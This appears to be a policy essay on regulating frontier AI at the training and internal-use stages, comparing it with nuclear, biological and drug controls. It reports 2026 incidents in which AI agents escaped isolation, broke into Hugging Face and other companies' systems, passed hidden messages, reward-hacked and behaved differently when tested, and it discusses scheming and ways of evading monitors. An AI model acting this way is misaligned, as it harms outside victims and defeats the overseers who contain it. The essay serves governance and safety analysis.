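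From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to add verification to the convention. Under the 2001 draft, members would have declared their most relevant facilities, allowed visits to them, and accepted investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat but could expose defence research and companies' trade secrets. Supporters, including many American allies, thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Both arguments had merit, but the American objection is hard to answer for any technology whose legal and illegal uses look alike. It resembles the conflict over monitoring in 1946. The talks collapsed. Members set up a working group in 2022 to reconsider compliance and verification, but the convention still has no inspectorate.

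### Controlling pathogens, experiments and DNA orders

Within a country, a government can do more, and the United States has added controls at three points. The oldest covers possession. In 1995 a man in Ohio with no good reason to have plague bacteria obtained them by mail order, and Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, it regulated possession too. A laboratory must now register before it can hold any of several dozen "select agents", and the FBI checks the people who will have access. But the FBI concluded that the letters had come from a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory who was authorised to work with anthrax. Possession rules do much less to prevent misuse by insiders than to keep outsiders from obtaining a pathogen.

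A registered laboratory with vetted staff could still run risky experiments, such as making a virus more contagious. The American government has mostly controlled such experiments through its research funding. From 2014 to 2017 it stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous, and it then funded them only after a special review. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order that halted federal funding for such dangerous experiments and told officials to write a replacement. Grant conditions can change quickly and don't bind companies that pay for their own research.

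Mail-order DNA weakens the rules on possession, because someone who can't obtain a virus may be able to build it. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Many sellers voluntarily compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal grants to buy only from sellers who do this. The 2025 order required a revised version of this rule within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The rule applies to the researchers, so a seller that can do without their business can skip the screening. Poor screening is also easy to evade. In a 2024 test, researchers at MIT disguised or split up orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 sellers shipped them.

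For AI, the comparison with biology is closest after an open-weight release, when a rule would have to depend on what people do with their copies. Controls outside AI, such as DNA screening, can still help at that point. The comparison is much weaker before release, because some pathogens can be grown from soil samples in an ordinary laboratory, while training a frontier model takes far more equipment than a university biology department could hide. In that respect, AI is easier to govern than biology until the weights are released or leaked.

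### Two gates for medicines

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 a firm dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 moved control to the stage just before sale. A company had to submit evidence of safety to the FDA and could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

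The FDA's review of drugs before sale kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, but it came too late to protect patients who received the drug during testing. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. Doctors elsewhere then discovered that the drug had caused severe malformations in babies, about 10,000 of them worldwide. The company had already given it to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, which was legal because the law barely regulated testing. At least 17 affected children were born in the United States.

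Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies had to tell the FDA about planned human trials and obtain patients' consent, and the agency could stop a trial. Companies also had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and wait for the agency's explicit approval before selling it. Today a company may begin human trials 30 days after it submits its plans, unless the FDA objects. Chemists can still invent and make new compounds without the agency's permission, since a compound harms hardly anyone while it stays in the laboratory. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency still shapes research, because companies design their studies to satisfy the officials who can keep a drug off the market. The power to veto a product at a late stage can therefore give a regulator some control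 over earlier stages.

After approving a drug, the FDA mostly leaves its use to doctors, who may prescribe it "off label", for an illness or a group of patients that the agency never assessed. A 2006 study by Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were off label and that most of these uses had little or no scientific support. For a few dangerous drugs, the agency restricts distribution as a condition of approval. It approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors and pharmacies may supply it, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. An AI company uses a similar control when it gives a dangerous capability only to vetted users.

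Testing before sale misses harms that are rare or slow to appear. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Testing also delays good medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them better on average. Critics point out that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too.

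Drug regulation is the most promising of the three precedents for a model that is still on its maker's servers. There is one identifiable company, which has or can produce the evidence and wants something the authority can withhold. The thalidomide case is also a good argument against waiting until release, because the American victims were harmed during what the company called testing, much as Hugging Face was in 2026. But the law can safely let chemists work unsupervised because a drug can't leave the laboratory by itself, and nobody can assume the same of a capable model in training. The first dose in a human trial is also much easier to identify than the moment when a company's engineers start relying on a new model.

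Evidence from testing also differs between drugs and AI models. A pill has the same effect whether or not someone is running a trial, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Criminals also look for harmful uses of a model that the testers missed, whereas patients rarely try to make a drug do harm. A pill's composition stays fixed after approval, while a developer can retrain a model the following week. Finally, the FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses, but a general-purpose model has no list of approved uses, so practically everything people do with it would be off label.

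### What decided the stage

In all three fields, governments put their main control at the last point where they could still recognise the danger and act on it, if the countries or companies concerned would tolerate control there. Four conditions largely determined that point.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None | Rarely | Advanced chips |
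| Visible facilities | Reactors and most enrichment plants | Ordinary laboratories | Clinics and factories | Data centres, but not what they compute |
| Legitimate use of the same things | Electricity, medicine | Vaccines, most of biology | Treatment of the sick | Nearly every kind of office work and research |
| Reversibility | Plants can dilute the uranium again | None once a disease spreads | Companies can stop sales, but injuries remain | Good until the weights or the model's actions get out |

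A government can tolerate a dangerous stockpile for a while if it can later be converted to civilian use, and this reversibility deserves more attention than it gets. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, and American power stations used the diluted uranium as fuel.

The best comparison for AI changes from stage to stage. Before training, AI resembles nuclear weapons because it depends on a scarce input. While only the company holds the weights, a regulator can treat it roughly as the FDA treats a drug maker, though the model may act before anyone has approved it. After an open-weight release, the biological case fits best, because a government can only try to control purposes it can't see and rely on defences outside the model, such as DNA screening. A regulator that wants to use the FDA's methods has to do so before the weights are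 published or stolen, because those methods require a company that can still withhold the product.

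## Whether preventing misalignment requires authority over training

A review just before release comes too late for a model that does its damage during development, so people who worry about misalignment often want public authority to begin earlier, at training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned model can do serious harm before its developer releases it.
2. Tests of a finished model may not reveal how it will behave outside the test.
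3. The faults arise during training, and training is the best place to correct them.
4. Developers under competitive pressure won't reliably stop themselves.
5. A public authority must therefore reach training.

"Reach" could mean the power to read a company's training records, set rules for how it trains, or refuse to let it train at all. Someone could accept all four premises and still support only the first and mildest of these powers.

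### Harm before release

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it didn't intend to release. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that carry out computer tasks on their own, and meant to keep many of them isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. By May 26, an agent had reached the internet. The agents' activity brought the service down on July 4. OpenAI had rebuilt it by July 8, and the agents were back online the same day.

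Starting on July 11, the agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking skills. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data.

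OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. In the worst incident, the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, the model published harmful software that 15 real systems ran before the hosting site removed it after about an hour. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

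Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had made that false. The mistake explains much of what happened, but in all four runs that affected the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by Meta's and Google's models, also during security tests.

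All these break-ins happened during tests, which count as internal use rather than training. OpenAI's September 20 incident is a clearer reason for authority over training itself. During a training run, a model got past the company's network restrictions and, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, reached an outside chatbot. The access was limited and the known consequences were slight.

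Models from four companies have therefore acted on outsiders' systems without permission, before or independently of any release. Concluding that they could do *serious* harm still requires some extrapolation, because the victims lost credentials and data rather than, say, the use of a hospital. But the extrapolation is small, since agents that can take over an AI company's servers could probably take over a hospital's.

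### What tests of a finished model miss

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after training against this behaviour. But the models' written reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

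Anthropic's model Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, treating the real internet as a simulation. Before it published the harmful software, it wrote in its reasoning that doing so on the real internet would be wrong. It then rationalised that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Making tests more realistic, the usual remedy for models that recognise tests, could make this mistake more common, because a model that has been through many lifelike simulations has less reason to conclude that a lifelike target is real.

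Tests can also miss a problem because nobody thought to look for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company's staff had begun to use. The model failed in ways the pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI suspended access while it built new tests and better monitoring.

Tests can still find misalignment. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the reasons: the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Bad results are convincing because a model is unlikely to make itself look less trustworthy than it is. Good results are weaker evidence, but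 a regulator at the release stage would have to rely on them every time it approved a model.

Training records can fill part of the gap. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its main July model, it found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits had become more common as training went on. A tester who receives only the finished model can't see that trend. But OpenAI discovered it after the break-in, using monitors it had improved with hindsight, so the records help mainly when somebody already knows what to look for. The limits of testing are a good reason to want information about training but a weaker reason to want control over it, because watching a model in use can also reveal what the tests missed.

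### Where the faults arise and who can correct them

OpenAI traces much of the July incident to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its makers didn't intend. If the grader misses a cheat, training makes that kind of cheat more likely. In one case, an agent meant to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks that rewarding such behaviour may have made the model more likely to try similar things during the hacking tests. It also believes that the agents' unauthorised messages came from training that taught models to work in teams.

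The agents had also not learned to give up. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping. This explanation is OpenAI's analysis of its own failure, and parts of it are conjecture, but it fits how reinforcement learning works.

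It is less clear whether training is also the best place to correct the faults. OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during hacking exercises, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, without any change to its weights. But those additions protect people only where someone applies them, and a thief who steals the weights won't apply them.

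If a model learns during training to hide its plans, later controls can't easily repair that. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Suppose a grader reads those notes during training and gives a low score whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model may learn to stop cheating, or only to stop writing about it. For this reason, OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see the reasoning. If a company ignores this advice, a rule requiring it to monitor the model's reasoning after training will achieve much less.

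Even when a fault has to be corrected in training, a regulator may not need authority over training. OpenAI hopes to train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further with reinforcement learning and use it for later models. A regulator with authority over release could also bring about retraining by refusing a faulty model and leaving the company to fix it, just as the FDA shapes drug research through its power over sales. This works if a late test can detect the fault and the model hasn't already caused harm. The claim that faults arise in training therefore does little to support public authority over training unless the two claims before it also hold.

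### How far companies stop themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic held back their own work several times in 2026.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The July incident and Astra's hacking skills |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
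| September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Poor results on alignment tests |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no particular incident |

ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the September stop, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on October 1. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic delayed its pretraining from November to January and may delay it further.

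These decisions count against the view that companies under pressure never stop. Anthropic's delay is the best evidence, because no embarrassing incident forced it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't punish the company, though they may have had other reasons to buy. OpenAI's cancelled release is weaker evidence of willingness to make sacrifices. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

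OpenAI's pauses all followed a failure or a worrying result, and in July the company stopped late. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what the agents had been doing, and the hacking tests resumed. Competition may have played no part in this. A company can also fail to stop because the people who notice a danger aren't the people who decide whether to stop. In that case, an outside authority would help only if it noticed the danger sooner or got the warning to someone who could act on it.

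Written promises have been less dependable than the pauses might suggest. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that early company policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in such cases and would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later it delayed a model anyway, a welcome decision that no one could have counted on.

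OpenAI's promises also had gaps. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "high" capabilities, and added safeguards during development only for models at the "critical" level. The agents broke into Hugging Face about four weeks before OpenAI determined, on August 7, that Astra might be critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company had also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk didn't rise.

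Both companies now say that they need common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei also considers voluntary action insufficient, and that critics worry regulation could give established companies more influence over the standards. The companies may well hope to benefit from regulation, but the competitive pressure they describe is consistent with the escape clauses in their own policies.

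A company might also stop exactly when its own standards require and still go too far. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that even the best practices Anthropic wants others to copy are woefully inadequate. The 2026 pauses can't show whether companies' standards are strict enough, because each company was judging by its own. Nor do they show whether a developer with weaker finances would give up anything.

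### Containment without permission to train

Someone who accepts all of this might still let companies train whatever models they like. An authority could require companies to isolate each model from outside systems, monitor it, and restrict staff use until they have good evidence about its behaviour. A misaligned model could then exist without being able to hurt anyone, much as dangerous microbes can exist in a secure laboratory.

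The summer's incidents strongly support this reply. OpenAI hadn't applied the protections it uses on its released products to the hacking tests. It says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. It also believes the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had made clear which systems were off limits.

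Containment has also improved since. OpenAI now trains its most capable models on stored web pages instead of giving them live internet access, and ITHome reports that the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation of the work it covers, which is a substantial burden but a much smaller one than not training the model.

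Capable models are hard to isolate. The September escape came after two months of work on isolation. OpenAI then had its own agents attack the training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that they could use to reach the internet. Some escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and agents found a hidden way to pass messages to each other. OpenAI was right to look for these flaws and says it has fixed them. But its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on isolation alone for highly capable models. Monitoring is the obvious second layer, and it works best on models whose training has left their reasoning readable.

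Whether a given rate of escapes is acceptable depends on how much harm a single escape can do. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. Suppose better containment and monitoring made such runs a hundred times rarer. (This factor comes from OpenAI's test of ChatGPT's normal surroundings and is only an illustration.) The expected number in another 141,006 runs would be 0.06, or about a 6% chance of at least one. Many people would accept that risk if an escape led to stolen credentials, but probably not if it could shut down a power grid.

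The calculation is probably too optimistic, because it treats the runs as independent. In July, one OpenAI agent found a way out and told the others. A weakness that only one agent in 20,000 would discover can become available to all of them within hours, so the danger depends more on whether the agents can communicate than on the number of separate runs.

Containment is a serious alternative to making companies ask permission to train, but it still requires authority over training. The model that escaped on September 20 was in training, so a containment rule that covered it would have to govern how companies train models. To enforce the rule, an authority would need access to the training systems and some power to halt a run that broke it. Controls only on internal use and release would not have applied to that run.

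### Information, conditions and prohibition

The three powers that an authority might have over training depend on different parts of the argument.

| Power over training | Premises it needs | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| To obtain information | Harm can occur before release, or tests miss how a model will behave | Companies won't reliably volunteer the information |
| To set conditions on containment and monitoring | Harm can occur before release, and companies won't reliably stop themselves | The conditions work, and inspectors can check them |
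| To set conditions on training methods | Faults arise in training and are hard to correct or detect later, and companies won't reliably stop themselves | Somebody knows which methods are safer |
| To forbid a run | All four | No available conditions would make the run safe enough |

A power to obtain information is the easiest to justify, because it doesn't depend on believing that companies are reckless or that containment will fail. Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this on September 18, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If companies had been required to examine their records and report what they found, the victims might have known months earlier.

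An authority setting conditions on training could start from *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on September 29. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers would check their training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit those flaws, and limit how often a model may recognise a test before the company has to hold it back. For containment, they would use partly trained models to attack the training environment and find its gaps. They would also keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards, and run live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

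An inspector could check some of these requirements fairly easily, such as whether the records are tamper-proof or whether a grader can see the model's reasoning. Checking whether a company has removed enough flawed tasks would be much harder, because nobody knows how many is enough. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover pretraining or internal use, and OpenAI's process for approving the next stage relies on the company's own advisers and a committee of its foundation's board. An authority could adopt the requirements but insist that someone outside the company judge whether they are met.

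Conditions on training must be backed by some power to stop a run, because a fine a year later can't recover an agent that has escaped. But halting a run until the company meets the conditions is very different from forbidding one that already meets them. Amodei has moved towards supporting the first. In June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted inspections before models are released and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous ones. By November he wanted risk assessments before training or internal deployment, and a block on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still opposed a general pause.

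Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. To justify such a ban as a protection against misalignment, its supporters have to show that a company couldn't contain, monitor and correct the model well enough even if an authority required it to. The weaknesses that OpenAI's agents found in its training environment are some evidence for this. The evidence would be much stronger if models kept escaping after companies had taken training off the internet and monitored every run. So far, the incidents give a government good reason to inspect training and set conditions on it, but they don't show that those conditions would fail.

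## Oversight of models used inside the company before release

Conditions on training don't determine what a company may do with a trained model, which its own staff can use long before anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research primer by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, defines internal deployment, or internal use, as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The primer reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished its speech model Voice Engine more than a year before outsiders could use it.

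Once a company uses a model internally, it relies on the model's work as it did not during training, but before release no customers, journalists or independent researchers can notice when something goes wrong. A regulator who inspected only training and release could miss a period in which the model has more freedom than it will have as a product.

### Work that outsiders can't see

Suppose an engineer asks Heron to make the company's training program faster. Heron writes new code, tests it on the company's chips, compares the results and adds the best version to the software that will train its successor. It needs permissions the company would never give a customer, such as access to its private code and the ability to start a training run. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that companies often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which carry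 out any request, including those the public version would refuse. Some employees may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that govern the model's behaviour. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is speculative, because companies publish so little about how they use their own models.

Company publications suggest that models already do a lot of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that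 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and OpenAI wrote the definition it says it has met. The numbers are hard to compare. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 remark by Dario Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code, which is more than the company's figure for 2026, so the two probably count different things. Writing code is only part of research, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed a person to step in. Even if Anthropic's ratings are too high, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months probably reflects a real change, provided the company rated both months the same way.

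### Loss of control and undetected power

Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. In one, people lose control of AI because a company has used it to automate AI research. Heron helps build a better version of itself, the company uses that version to help build the next, and the time for testing between versions shrinks with each round.

Stix and colleagues offer a rough calculation. Better algorithms currently cut the computation needed for a given performance to about a third each year, close to the rate Carlsmith cites. If automated research raised the yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. That would double the rate of progress, although Stix and colleagues call it a tripling. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold gain each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

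The danger is greater if Heron is scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Stix and colleagues imagine a model with the broad mission of improving AI research. It makes training much cheaper, so the developers give it more computing power and autonomy. Ethics reviews and human objections then slow it down. It finds ways around them, and training reinforces these workarounds because they get results. Eventually the model might hide copies of itself, tamper with monitoring, or sabotage safety research that could expose it. This scenario depends on several things going wrong, and the primer assumes, without showing, that some models used for research will scheme. But the idea that training can reinforce workarounds is no longer speculative, because OpenAI has described how its agents learned to cheat.

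In the other scenario, the model follows instructions, and a company or a few people inside it gain power that nobody else can check. Better algorithms don't require new data centres, so outsiders who track chip purchases and electricity use might get no warning. Secrecy makes both scenarios worse. Requiring companies to report what their internal models can do would reduce that secrecy without giving any official the power to stop the work.

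### What the rules oblige a company to do

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* have nearly identical clauses on internal use. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both sets of clauses apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it will meet their duties under the AI Act. The European column below follows Kwon and Casper's account.

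| Duty | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal use, with a review before "extensive" internal use | The same | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including development |
| Regular reporting | Confidential summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | General description of the company's procedures; detailed report when a model goes on the market |
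| Reporting incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents, even if the company never releases the model |
| Registration | None | Before developing or operating a model, renewed every two years | Not mentioned |

The California and New York laws mostly require companies to have a procedure and follow it. Nobody outside the company has to approve a model before staff use it, and neither law defines how much risk is acceptable, so a company with a lax framework could comply by following it. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company these clauses cover. Both states require a public report on a model only when the company makes it available to others, so the public learns little about models used only internally. California's lawmakers replaced a requirement to publish the internal-use assessments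 with a requirement for confidential summaries, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

The incident rules are also narrow. Most reportable incidents must involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, a company has to report only if a model deceives it to get around its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have been reportable under these rules.

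### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in these rules: unclear scope, compliance checks that don't follow a changing system, and missing information.

The scope is unclear in both American states because neither law defines "extensive" internal use. The term could depend on the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs, or how far the company relies on its work. In Europe, the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those made solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial AI development shouldn't count as scientific research. They also think that a model built into an internal system generally counts as being on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that a purely internal model doesn't trigger the detailed report that the Code requires when a model goes on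 the market.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both the California law and the EU Code, shows how much discretion this leaves developers. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models that it uses internally, but OpenAI doesn't say which cases. For internal models, the framework covers only the risk that a model circumvents oversight. California's clause covers any catastrophic risk from internal use and gives circumvention as one example. OpenAI's framework wouldn't cover an employee getting an internal model's help with a biological weapon, because the model wouldn't have circumvented oversight. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may cover that case, but OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law.

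Checks fall behind because a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. The EU Code goes further, since new tools or more computing power can trigger a reassessment, but the company still decides whether a change is material. Under its framework, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and it can skip an update if it plans to release a stronger model within a month.

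The missing information makes the other two gaps hard to close. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a company's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know that there was something to ask for. Its ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only once a model left the company. New York's registration helps officials find the developers, but the form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the models a company is running. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors who work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in.

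### Whether a check before internal use could replace authority over training

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, gives three reasons to oversee models before release: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue aims that nobody intended. METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, if not earlier. A government could apply this with a simple rule that lets companies train any model but requires approval before staff use it in their work. The regulator could then examine an actual model rather than just a plan, and failed experiments would need no approval.

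METR's argument also implies that such a rule would miss two risks. Switching a model off ends the risks of internal use, but a thief can still steal the weights. Security rules for stored weights could address theft without requiring anyone to approve the training. A harder problem is that a model can misbehave while still in training, as METR observes, because with reinforcement learning there may be no clear point at which training stops and use begins.

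Suppose Heron's reinforcement learning takes twelve weeks (the figures are invented), and the company saves and tests a copy of the weights every week. In week 4 the latest copy is better at programming than the model the staff have been using, so some engineers switch to it. In week 6 they use a newer copy to write practice tasks for Heron and grade Heron's attempts, so that copy is in internal use while Heron is still being trained, and it is being used to train Heron.

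If the engineers ask for approval in week 4 and the review takes two weeks, two newer copies will exist by the time the approval arrives. The company can use the outdated copy or apply again for a newer one. If the approval also covers later copies, the company will be using copies the authority hasn't checked.

Continual testing is better, but it needs a safety margin. Say the authority wants Heron confined before it scores 50% on a test of hacking skills, and the score rises by 5 points a week. The company runs the test every four weeks and gets the result a week later. If one result is just below the level at which the authority acts, five weeks of training can pass before the next result arrives, and the score can rise by another 25 points. The authority therefore has to act at 25%. In general, it has to act at

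*L* − *g* × (*i* + *d*),

where *L* is the limit, *g* the weekly gain, *i* the number of weeks between tests and *d* the delay before a result. With weekly tests and results within a day, the authority could wait until about 44%. With a test every three months, the formula gives a negative number, so no trigger would be low enough. Real models don't improve at a steady rate, and one that recognised the test might hide what it can do, so the margin should be wider still.

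Even the strictest check before internal use would come too late for a model that escapes during training, as OpenAI's did on September 20. Such a check could still replace approval for pretraining, where the main danger is theft. It can't replace oversight of reinforcement learning, because the regulator would need test results during the run and the power to have the model confined when a score got too high. Oversight of training can't replace control over internal use either, because a company could isolate Heron perfectly during training and then let it manage the data centre months before a regulator at the release stage could intervene.

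Rules could avoid the blurred boundary altogether. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could be based on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive systems, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria fit the danger well, but regulators would have to depend on the company's own account for much of the evidence. Kwon and Casper also mention requiring a check once the total computation used to run a model reaches a limit. Because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, such a limit could cover both training and office work. It would be easier to verify, but it would not distinguish harmless summaries from attempts at hacking that used the same amount of computation.

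Another way is to examine the company instead of each model. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small operation without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything, so it doesn't depend on deciding when internal use begins. But the companies took part voluntarily, could redact private information, and could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out.

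## What legal authority over a training run would consist of

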